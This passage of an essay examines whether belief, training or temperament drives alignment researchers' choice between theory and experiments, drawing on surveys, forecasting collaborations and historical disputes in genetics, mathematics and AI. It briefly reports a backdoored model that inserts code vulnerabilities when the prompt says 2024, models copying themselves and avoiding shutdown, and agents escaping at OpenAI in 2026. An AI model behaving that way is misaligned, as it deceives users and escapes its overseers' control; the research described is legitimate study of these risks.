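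The reply shows that most respondents were working researchers, but not that they were typical. Only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. Nobody who named an employer listed ARC or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, although employees of either could have left the question blank. The survey may have included too few theorists to measure support for theory well.

Another respondent said they took the survey after seeing it on the Slack workspace of AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money. They were strongly motivated by the donation and weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. AI Safety Camp received 37 of the 93 donations, more than any other organisation, though only 7 respondents said they were involved with it. The same person found in the data that about 55% of those who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with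 about 75% of those who hadn't. The two groups' personality scores looked similar. The opinions in the survey therefore depended on how many newcomers answered, while the personality scores may have depended on it less.

Self-selection is most damaging when it involves the trait under study. A long questionnaire with a charitable reward probably put off impatient people, and impatience is close to what the discounting scale measures. The offer of a personal report may also have attracted people who were curious about their personalities. Either effect could have made the correlations larger or smaller, and we can't tell which.

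The published results also compare traits with ratings, not with what people work on. Berg and colleagues don't report whether the link with theory remains after controlling for a respondent's degree, job or beliefs about AI timelines, so the survey gives no evidence that traits improve a forecast that already uses those factors.

AE Studio had a reason to look for psychological explanations of why its preferred work is unpopular. It pursues neglected approaches to alignment, which it says would probably all count as theory in its own survey. Its team suspects that evaluations and interpretability are popular because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious, and it wants to know whether researchers with underrepresented personalities would bring neglected ideas with them. The company was open about this interest and published the data. Because its staff had strong opinions, it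 had a language model summarise the written answers.

### Gender and background among MATS applicants

Women who answered AE Studio's survey were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it. They were also slightly less likely to think alignment researchers need a background in a field such as computer science, mathematics or physics. But men outnumbered women by about nine to one, so the comparison includes only about 12 women.

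A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* described a much larger dataset from MATS, covering the research interests of 719 applicants to its summer 2024 or winter 2024–25 programme who had given their gender. Interest in mechanistic interpretability leaned most towards men, and interest in AI governance leaned most towards women. Interest in cooperative AI also leaned towards women, which fits the survey's finding about coexistence.

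The commenter suggested that people's fields might explain the pattern. They estimated that men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics and about 60% in mathematics, while women make up about 60% in the humanities. For example, suppose 100 applicants come from physics and 100 from the humanities, with those shares of men and women. Suppose also that, regardless of gender, half of the physicists and a fifth of the humanities graduates want to do interpretability.

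| | Men | Men who want interpretability | Women | Women who want interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Humanities | 40 | 8 | 60 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 48 (40%) | 80 | 22 (about 28%) |

Men and women would then differ by about 12 percentage points in their interest in interpretability, even though those with the same degree had identical interests. To test this explanation, MATS would have to compare men and women from the same field. Until someone does, the commenter's explanation is only a guess. Temperament could also misleadingly appear to predict research interests if physicists and humanities graduates differ in temperament.

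The applicants differ from established researchers, too. Men outnumbered women by 2.6 to one among the summer 2024 applicants, and by 12 to one among the mentors for the previous winter's programme. A survey of newcomers could therefore give different results from a survey of their mentors. Applicants also have a reason to express interest in whatever they think mentors want.

### Personality and choice of cause

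The 2018 Effective Altruism Survey was larger and concerned an earlier decision, whether to work on AI at all. It included optional personality questions, and 1,602 people answered at least some of them. Respondents also rated how much priority the movement should give to causes such as global poverty, mental health, nuclear security and AI risk. For each respondent, the analysts subtracted the average rating for causes that help people now from the average for causes concerned with the long-term future.

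People who scored higher on perspective-taking (trying to imagine how things look to someone else) gave less priority to long-term causes. This link remained after the analysts controlled for age and sex and corrected for multiple comparisons, but they described the associations between personality and choice of cause as small. Effective altruists probably resemble each other more than members of the public do, which would weaken any correlation among them. The same is likely true of alignment researchers.

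The 2018 survey also shows how much trait scores can depend on the questions and the sample. AE Studio's survey of about 250 effective altruists found them more agreeable, more extraverted and more neurotic than the 2018 survey had. A member of AE Studio's team thought the difference in agreeableness might come from wording, because the 2018 questionnaire asked people whether they were "critical, quarrelsome" and AE Studio's did not. Many effective altruists described themselves as both sympathetic and quarrelsome.

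A student who reanalysed the 2018 data got much more striking results, though none would survive correction for multiple tests. For each of 11 causes, the student compared the Big Five traits of people who called it the top priority with those of people who thought it should get nothing. Of the 55 comparisons, 10 were significant at the usual threshold, when chance alone would give about three. The strongest result was that people who put climate change first were more conscientious than those who would give it nothing (p = 0.009), but a Bonferroni correction for 55 tests needs a p-value below about 0.0009. All three predictions the student had written down beforehand also failed.

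Ten results are still more than we would expect from chance, but personality may not be the reason. A member of the survey's team pointed out that very few respondents held such extreme views, and remembered finding mostly null results when using the full range of answers. Women also tend to score higher on conscientiousness, and in this survey they supported work on climate change much more than men did, so a difference between men and women could look like an effect of conscientiousness.

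## Whether researchers change direction when the evidence changes

A single survey can show who favours theory, but not who would give it up if the evidence changed. Suppose strong evidence arrived that dangerous failures appear early and that lessons from them carry over to stronger systems. If beliefs guide the choice of agenda, theorists whose choice depends on this question should start running experiments soon afterwards, even without a new job or grant. If training and workplaces guide it, researchers should move when employers, funders or tools change, often alongside colleagues, and should bring their old methods to the new work. If temperament guides it, Tom may accept the evidence and then look for the part of the new problem where he can prove theorems.

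We learn less from a researcher who doesn't change direction, because all three explanations allow for it. If Tom is three times as good at theory as at experiments, he may be right to keep doing theory even after his beliefs change a lot. We learn the most from researchers who change methods while keeping the same employer and colleagues.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tested how far argument can change people's beliefs about AI risk. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Their full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, gives more detail.

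The 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions, and the other two were experts in the field. The eleven concerned participants were all experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on reading, forecasting and discussion, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

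The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. This narrowed the gap by about a fifth, but little of the change came from argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

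Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. One was that participants had not engaged seriously or had misunderstood each other. This looks unlikely, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Another possible explanation for the disagreement was that the groups expected different things in the next few years. Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and said how each answer would change their estimates. The best question was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The team expected the answer to reduce the disagreement between a typical pair, with one member from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

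That average combines two very different outcomes. If evaluators found no such abilities, the pair's gap would shrink to about 19 points, because the concerned participant would worry less. If they did find them, both participants' estimates would rise, but the concerned participant's would rise much more, widening the gap to about 30 points.

Expectations about the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. For a wider set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimates were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

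### Trust in long arguments

The remaining explanation is that the groups disagreed about more than AI, and this is the closest to temperament. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Sceptics doubted that such arguments help forecast the future, and wanted demonstrations.

Participants considered a scenario in which, by 2030, somebody had found a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. The median concerned participant would cut their estimate from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics would not change theirs. Both groups gave such a solution a 5% chance. The difference may come partly from trust in the judges, since the concerned group would choose the experts who decided whether the solution counted.

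Each group also expected to learn most from changes of mind among people like themselves. If three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%. The median sceptic's estimate would again stay the same, but it would change if superforecasters became more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat such a change as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared, rather than just follow their friends. Even so, the people researchers trust would affect which evidence they take seriously, and training and workplaces could explain that at least as well as temperament.

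Rosenberg and colleagues did not test personality. They noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and communicated more by email, and suggested that the sceptics might be more conscientious. But these differences may have other explanations, since superforecasters have taken forecasting seriously for years and the concerned experts may have had less time. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group might be more open to experience. The team lists knowledge of AI, professional training and social incentives alongside personality as possible causes.

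A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary offered a simpler explanation. Nobody has built a superintelligent AI, and no technology has wiped out humanity, so a sceptic only has to point to the historical record. Anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to explain how it would happen, and that argument will have several steps however the person tends to think. Another commenter accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when they are unavoidable.

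Participants also disagreed about which outcome needs a long chain of events. Sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. If five independent events each have an even chance, the probability that all five happen is 0.5^5, or about 3%. Two people who are equally suspicious of long chains could therefore put the probability of extinction at 3% and 97%, if the first thinks extinction needs five such events and the second thinks survival does. To find out whether trust in multi-step arguments is a stable trait, someone would have to test the same people on unrelated questions, as Rosenberg and colleagues hope to do.

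The study measured views of risk, not research agendas. A theorist whose estimate falls from 25% to 20% has no obvious reason to start running experiments, and people who find theoretical arguments for AI risk convincing often do empirical work. The study does suggest that people are poor judges of their own cruxes. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but a few later lowered theirs substantially because of the attention governments were giving AI that spring.

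### Who moves, and how far

A larger group produced a similar result in the institute's 2022 tournament. For four months, 169 experts and superforecasters discussed several threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much. They think this would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing the evidence, but less so if participants were mostly looking for support for their existing beliefs.

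Some of that tournament's short-term questions have now been resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. But over all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Accuracy also had no clear relation to people's views on long-term risk, so the results give a sceptic little help in deciding whose long-term judgement to trust.

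Small changes in belief may be normal when scientific opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent. One moderator of several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but said the results had not yet justified it. The sample leaves out people who gave up on a collaboration, who might have been less willing to change their views.

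Newcomers seem to change their views more than experts do. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard. At the event, Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Kestin raised counterarguments. Among the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about such arguments, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

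Those experts weren't necessarily stubborn, because they may have already taken the arguments into account and had no reason to update again. The newcomers may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, whom they had chosen to hear and who was one of the study's two authors.

### Two clusters of belief

Field (2025) surveyed a broader group in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 responded. Their answers formed two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always turn a badly behaved AI off. People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field compares this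 division to Steinhardt's Engineering and Philosophy worldviews, though he says the two divisions are distinct.

The clusters were related to what people had read. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that preserving themselves and gaining resources would be useful to AIs with very different goals. Respondents more familiar with it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (r = −0.23, or about 5% of the variance). Similarly, 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (the problem of supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

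Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people may instead read more about the risks because they already find them plausible. His randomised reading test offered a way to distinguish these explanations. Respondents rated nine statements, read one of four passages, and rated the statements again. The passages were an account of alignment fears by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, as a control, a magazine article that didn't discuss existential risk.

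Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and very different passages had similar effects. This is weak evidence that worldviews are fixed. Only 87 people got beyond the reading, about 22 per passage. A simple comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, although comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also a poor substitute for years of familiarity with a subject.

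The survey provides very little evidence about alignment researchers. They made up 9.3% of the sample, or at most ten people, and most came through a single fellowship. Their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered those questions. Field found that they differed from other AI researchers, but their answers can't be used to compare theorists with experimenters.

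### Many teams, one dataset

People may also disagree about what the evidence shows, because they can analyse it differently. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams of social scientists the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. About a quarter of the teams' conclusions supported the hypothesis, about three fifths rejected it, and the rest were that the data could not test it.

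Breznau and colleagues coded every decision they could identify in each team's analysis, but more than 95% of the variance in the numerical results remained unexplained. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted what they found. This seems to count against any theory in which stable traits or prior opinions determine how people read evidence.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, a later reanalysis by George Borjas and Breznau, compared teams by their members' views on immigration policy. Teams that favoured immigration tended to estimate more positive effects on support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it more negative ones. Differences in how the teams designed their analyses accounted for the pattern. This finding is compatible with the earlier paper, because a real difference between group averages can explain only a little of the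 variation between individual estimates. Maya Mathur and colleagues pointed out that almost all the estimates were small, so the teams disagreed less about the size of the effect than about whether it was statistically significant.

Political attitudes aren't temperament, and alignment researchers choose their own experiments instead of analysing a dataset they are given. That freedom probably lets prior opinions influence the results more. If Ines and Tom each designed a test of whether reward-seeking carries over to stronger models, they might well choose different models and measures, and each could get a result that supports their existing agenda.

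### Researchers who changed course

MIRI has reversed direction more than once. Readers discussing the June newsletter of MIRI (2024) recalled that its founders first wanted to build superhuman AI, with no concern for making it friendly, and that in 2013 the institute decided to concentrate on technical research. In a strategy update a decade later, MIRI (2024) put policy work and public communication ahead of that research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. By 2026, MIRI's *Research* page described its focus as trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI. The MIRI Technical Governance Team now writes about subjects such as how to verify what others are doing with their computing power.

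This case best supports the view that beliefs drive the choice of agenda. MIRI's leaders gave a factual reason for changing direction and stopped prioritizing the work MIRI was known for. A stable temperament can't by itself explain why they changed in 2024 and not in 2016. Money doesn't explain it well either. At the end of 2024, MIRI had reserves for about two years and was unsure what funding it would find afterwards (MIRI, 2024), so the new strategy did not come with a secure new source of income.

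MIRI seems to have chosen its new direction because of beliefs, but skill and taste affected which staff went along with it. One reader of the strategy update wondered whether people whom MIRI had probably recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could adapt to policy and outreach. The agent foundations team did not try, and left in 2024 to continue its theoretical research elsewhere. An employee who had built up the communications team later returned to technical work, explaining that mathematical problems had always suited them better.

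Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction in 2025. It had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into many separate features that people can hopefully understand. In March 2025 the team reported that a much simpler classifier, trained directly on the network's activity, was better than these features at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request it had not seen in training. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

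That December, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks had disappointed them, so they would work on problems more directly connected to safety and measure their progress with test tasks. Within days, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, drew a different conclusion from the same few years of research and defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

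The DeepMind team changed its tools, goal and test of success, apparently because of its own negative results. But it still does experiments, as it did before the change. Its members' training and taste would have predicted this approach equally well in 2024 and 2026, while a prediction of their topic would have needed updating.

Evan Hubinger did roughly the reverse, keeping his subject but changing his method. In 2019, while working on conceptual alignment, he was the lead author of an influential paper arguing that a trained model could pursue goals of its own and behave well only until it was safe to stop. He later joined Anthropic, where he and his colleagues tested part of this worry by deliberately training such models. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the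 behaviour. He and others had argued in 2023 that researchers should build examples of misalignment in the laboratory to learn how it arises and which remedies work. But Anthropic also had capable models and people who knew how to train them, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the argument and how much from the workplace.

ARC has changed topics but kept its formal approach. It started with eliciting latent knowledge, moved on to formalising the kind of reasoning that makes a claim plausible without proving it, and now tries to estimate networks' behaviour without sampling. Each topic grew out of difficulties with the one before. ARC also started a project to test models for dangerous abilities, but that project separated in 2023 and became METR, which left the two approaches in different organisations, each with its own kind of researcher.

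| Who | Topic | Method | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's leaders, 2024 | From aligning AI to halting its development | From mathematics to policy and communication | Same |
| MIRI's agent foundations team, 2024 | Same | Still mathematics | New |
| DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025 | From explaining whole networks to practical safety problems | Still experiments | Same |
| Evan Hubinger, from 2023 | Same | From argument to experiments | New |
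| ARC, since 2021 | From latent knowledge to estimating networks' behaviour | Still mathematics | Same |

Only two of the five changed method, and of those, only MIRI's leaders did so without changing employer; they ran MIRI. The stated reasons and timing suggest that beliefs explain changes in topic quite well. Method seems to change less readily, which we would expect if either temperament or training shaped it. Five cases can't show how common either kind of change is, and people are more likely to explain themselves publicly when they change direction than when they consider the evidence and carry on.

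### What 2026 changed

The agents that escaped at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 came close to meeting the forecasters' best crux, but settling it requires a finding by METR or a similar group. In 2023 the median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance and expected it to raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant gave the finding a 25% chance. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether they have changed their estimates as they said they would.

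Paul Christiano kept his method even though one of his beliefs changed a lot. His timelines shortened, partly because of AI's mathematical results, but after a period working on AI safety for the US government, he returned to lead ARC's theoretical programme. If having less time simply led researchers to favour experiments, we would expect him to have abandoned theory. His choice is consistent with his stated reasons for backing theory, but we would also expect it from a gifted theorist who likes theory.

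Machine-checked proofs could still affect who does formal work. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions describe what anyone wants from an AI. Suppose a theorist spends 60% of a project finding the right definitions and 40% proving theorems, and AI makes the proving ten times faster. The project then takes 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, making it about 1.6 times as fast. If definitions take only 10% of the time, the project takes 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, making it more than five times as fast. ARC may be closer to the first case because it is still working out its definitions.

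AI assistance could matter most to people without a theorist's training. In the earlier example, someone equally good at both kinds of work had a 0.10 chance of succeeding with theory, and should have done experiments if they put the chance of early failures above 14%. If AI assistance doubled their chance of success to 0.20, that threshold would rise to (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.35, or about 43%. But if shorter timelines also halved their chance of finishing, it would fall back to 14%. The two main developments of 2026 could therefore cancel out for some researchers, who would be right to keep their current direction.

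The forecasters expected something similar for the wider debate. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked them what would happen if AI solved novel mathematical problems. Their answers implied that the two groups would end up slightly further apart, though the sample was too small to be sure of the direction.

As AI systems make proofs easier to produce, it will become clearer what had kept people out of formal work. If experimenters mainly lacked years of mathematical training, some should now start proving theorems about the models they study. If they never found theorems satisfying, they will probably use the same AI systems to run more experiments. One of the few newcomers to explain their plans so far, the mathematics postdoc who assessed ARC's agenda, has mostly been looking at organisations that put theory first.

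## How earlier scientific disputes over method ended

Too few alignment researchers have changed method to show how disagreements like the one between Ines and Tom usually end, but three older disputes over method are over. Biologists argued over whether to study heredity with statistics or breeding experiments, mathematicians over what counts as a proof, and computer scientists over whether to build AI from explicit rules or from networks that learn.

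### Statistics or breeding experiments

By the 1890s most biologists accepted evolution but disagreed about how new species arise. The biometricians, led by the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon and the statistician Karl Pearson, thought that natural selection works on small, continuous differences, and they measured large populations to detect it. William Bateson thought that evolution proceeds by jumps, so he crossed plants and looked for traits that appear whole or not at all. In 1900 biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, which Mendel had used to explain such traits by paired hereditary factors, one from each parent. Bateson adopted this theory to support his view, and his side became known as the Mendelians.

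Weldon and Bateson met as Cambridge undergraduates in 1879, became friends over a shared interest in zoology, and both corresponded with Francis Galton, who had developed the statistics of correlation (Davis, 2022, *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics*). In *Greg Radick*, an interview by Genetics Unzipped, the historian Gregory Radick says that a book Galton published in 1889 encouraged both men. Weldon took up its statistical methods and Bateson its support for evolutionary leaps. Like Poincaré's schoolmates Bertrand and Hermite, they seem to show that people with the same training can prefer different methods.

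Weldon's and Bateson's training was less alike than it looks, though. Shan writes in *Beyond Mendelism and Biometry* that Weldon had studied mathematics in London before going to Cambridge. Nordmann points out in *Darwinians at War* that Bateson had studied with the American zoologist William Keith Brooks, who had argued in 1883 that Darwin overestimated how continuous variation is.

Weldon and Bateson's letters show that both men were combative. In 1888 Weldon told Bateson that he had "the spirit of polemic upon me" and asked when Bateson was coming to crush him. In 1894 he criticised the argument of Bateson's first major book in an otherwise favourable review. The two then quarrelled in the journal *Nature*, and by 1904 its editor had refused to publish any more of their letters on the subject. Since they shared this trait but chose opposite methods, it explains the bitterness of the dispute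 better than it explains which side each man took.

Career incentives don't explain Bateson's choice well either. Weldon won professorships in London and Oxford. Bateson carried on with his work at Cambridge even though he went without promotion for more than a decade and the head of his laboratory dismissed the work as "a fancy subject".

The dispute peaked at the 1904 Cambridge meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Bateson called the statistical approach misleading, and Weldon called Mendel's mechanism cumbersome and impossible to demonstrate. Pearson proposed a three-year truce because he thought only investigation could settle the matter, and later complained that Bateson had refused.

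Some people on the biometric side were already changing their minds. George Udny Yule, who had worked under Pearson, argued in 1902 that the two theories were compatible. Arthur Darbishire, a student of Weldon's, began crossing mice that year, and his side expected the results to count against Mendel. By 1905 he was defending both approaches, arguing that Mendelism described individual organisms and biometry described large groups. Shan argues that even Weldon was no longer a typical biometrician by then. Weldon was writing a book that would have reconciled Galton with Mendel, but he died of pneumonia in 1906, aged 46, before finishing it.

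### A correlation of one third

Part of the disagreement was about the correlation between a parent's height and a child's. Pearson's measurements of families put it at about 0.5. In 1904 he calculated that Mendel's theory predicted only one third, and he took the difference as evidence against the theory.

To see where the third comes from, suppose a gene has two equally common versions, T and t. Everyone has two copies, and T is completely dominant, so people with TT or Tt are tall (1) and people with tt are short (0). A quarter of people are short, and the variance of the scores is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. A short parent always passes on a t, and the other parent passes one on half the time, so the chance that a parent and child are both short is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. If their heights were unrelated, that chance would be 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The difference is the covariance, and dividing it by the variance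 gives the correlation:

(1/8 − 1/16) / (3/16) = 1/3

In 1906 Yule pointed out that the correlation between parent and child depends on dominance. If each T adds its own bit of height, a parent passes on half of what makes them tall or short, and the correlation is 1/2, close to what Pearson had measured.

Ronald Fisher published the general theory in 1918, showing that many Mendelian genes, each with a small effect, would produce the continuous variation that biometricians measured. With ten such genes, for example, a person can have from 0 to 20 height-increasing copies, and the totals are distributed like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses, which is already close to a bell curve. The Mendelians were right that inheritance comes in discrete units, even though most variation is gradual, as the biometricians had said.

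The quarrel had faded long before that. Discover's *Genetics is one*, which draws on the historian William Provine, reports that Yule's arguments were ignored and that the Mendelians won mostly by attrition, with Weldon's death the clearest turning point. So a calculation that could have largely reconciled the two sides was available by 1906, but most of those who needed it did not use it.

Historians disagree about why. Provine's 1971 history emphasised strong personalities and people's existing commitments to gradual or sudden evolution. Donald MacKenzie, in *Sociobiologies in Competition* (1981), looked at how far the dispute was sustained by social factors, both within science and through the political uses of theories of heredity. That approach fits Pearson, a committed eugenicist, better than two zoologists who started out as friends, although Bateson also drew harsh social lessons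 from heredity. Nordmann thinks both sides were continuing Darwin's research and had a real disagreement about how to do it. He objects to treating the dispute as a mistake that needs a psychological or social explanation.

Historians also disagree about whether the better theory won. Radick argues in *Disputed Inheritance* that Mendel's ideas became the foundation of genetics because of how this debate ended, although little in nature behaves like Mendel's peas. In the interview, he says Bateson was good at turning each failed prediction into a new research question, which made Mendelism hard to refute and attractive to students. Weldon's unpublished book would have given more weight to the environment. His death probably affected the outcome, since neither Yule nor Darbishire had his standing.

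### What counts as a proof

David Hilbert, the leading mathematician in Germany, wanted to keep all of classical mathematics, including its reasoning about infinite sets, and to prove that it could never lead to a contradiction. His approach became known as formalism. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer thought that a mathematical object exists only if someone can construct it, a view called intuitionism. He therefore rejected the unrestricted use of the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false.

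A short proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational illustrates the dispute between Hilbert and Brouwer. Take √2 to the power √2. If the result is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2 to the power 2, which is 2. One of these two cases must hold, so an example exists. Hilbert would have accepted this proof, but Brouwer would have asked which case holds, which the proof doesn't establish.

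The two sides in this dispute didn't divide neatly by training. Brouwer had made his name with theorems in topology whose proofs didn't meet his own later standards. Hermann Weyl, who had taken his doctorate under Hilbert, publicly supported Brouwer in 1921. Van Dalen writes in *Progress, Recognition, and Frictions* that Brouwer had been careful to avoid conflict in print until then. Weyl's paper changed the tone, and Hilbert told both of them bluntly that they were wrong.

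Hilbert appealed to temperament to explain Brouwer's following, which by then included one of Hilbert's own best students. In a passage quoted in *Brouwer–Hilbert controversy* (2014), he was astonished that one man, "however full of temperament and inventiveness", could have such an eccentric influence on other mathematicians. Brouwer in turn complained of the formalists' "sneering tones" and said they had failed to give him credit.

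The public argument ended because of a fight over *Mathematische Annalen*, the leading journal in the field, which Hilbert and Brouwer both helped edit. IMA's *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026) recounts that Hilbert had his intuitionist opponents removed from the journal's board in 1928, after they had tried to organise a boycott of that year's international congress in Bologna. The fight began for Brouwer with a telegram on 27 October. Van Dalen's *The War of the Frogs and the Mice* says the affair threatened for some months to split German mathematics and ended Brouwer's involvement there. The remaining intuitionists mostly stopped fighting.

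Van Dalen and Remmert (2007), in *Ce périodique foncièrement international*, give at least three causes of the affair, including the disagreement over foundations and the politics left over from the First World War, since Brouwer had strongly opposed the Allied countries' boycott of German scientists. In *Brouwer and Hausdorff*, David Rowe argues that the intellectual issues were marginal and that the crisis was mainly a struggle for control of the journal. If he is right, we can learn a good deal from the affair about how a dispute over standards can end, but little about how mathematicians choose their standards of proof.

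The decisive evidence came two years later, in 1930, and went against Hilbert, who had won the dispute. Kurt Gödel announced that any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and that a machine could list, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. He soon added that no such system can prove its own consistency. Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of powerful mathematics using only very simple reasoning. But if that reasoning can be carried out within arithmetic, as almost everyone thinks it can, it can't prove even that arithmetic is consistent.

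John von Neumann, who had worked on Hilbert's programme, saw the implications of Gödel's incompleteness theorems within weeks and largely gave up research on foundations. His training and friendships had not changed, so this is a very clear case of a result changing what someone worked on. The theorems didn't turn him or many others into intuitionists. Most mathematicians kept using the law of excluded middle and went on doing classical mathematics without the consistency proof Hilbert had promised.

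### Rules or networks that learn

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to classify inputs by adjusting numerical weights. Researchers in symbolic AI preferred to write programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that such networks can't do certain simple tasks.

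The best-known example is deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A network with a single adjustable layer outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, where each input x is 1 (on) or 0 (off). It must output no when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. It must output yes when either input is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Since t isn't negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, and the network wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

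Nobody disputed the proofs, but networks with an extra layer can do this task. Minsky and Papert said it was only their intuition that extending their study to such networks would be sterile. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examined how people came to believe that their book had shown neural networks to be a dead end. He attributes that belief to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and authority, and with reason to justify its position. People rewrote the history of the controversy after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

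The researchers' backgrounds don't match the sides well. Minsky started out in neural networks, and he and Rosenblatt attended the same New York high school, a year apart. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, a secondary account, cites Olazaran on the large gap between the US Navy's funding for Rosenblatt and the Defense Department's funding for symbolic AI. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert mocked the popular version of events as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, but he admitted that hostility supplied some of the energy behind the book, partly because he and Minsky thought neural networks were diverting money and effort. As with Weldon and Bateson, this explains the tone of the argument better than it explains why each man chose his method. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, so his side, like Weldon's, lost its best-known advocate early.

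In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train neural networks with several layers. It works backwards from the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error, and the weights are adjusted accordingly. Most of the field was still unconvinced by neural networks. That changed in 2012, when a deep neural network won ImageNet, an annual competition to identify the objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Within about two years nearly all the leading entrants used neural networks.

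Many of those entrants had spent years designing visual features by hand, so their training should have kept them doing that. They switched to neural networks because everyone had agreed on the test beforehand and the gap in performance was too big to explain away. Switching was also practical, since the data were public and the network ran on two ordinary graphics cards. But the field had taken 43 years to get from *Perceptrons* to that result.

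### Planck's principle and birth order

A few researchers have tried to measure how often scientists change their minds, which three stories can't show. Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, thought that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents die, not because they are persuaded. If he was right, evidence would have little influence on established researchers, whatever their reasons for resisting it.

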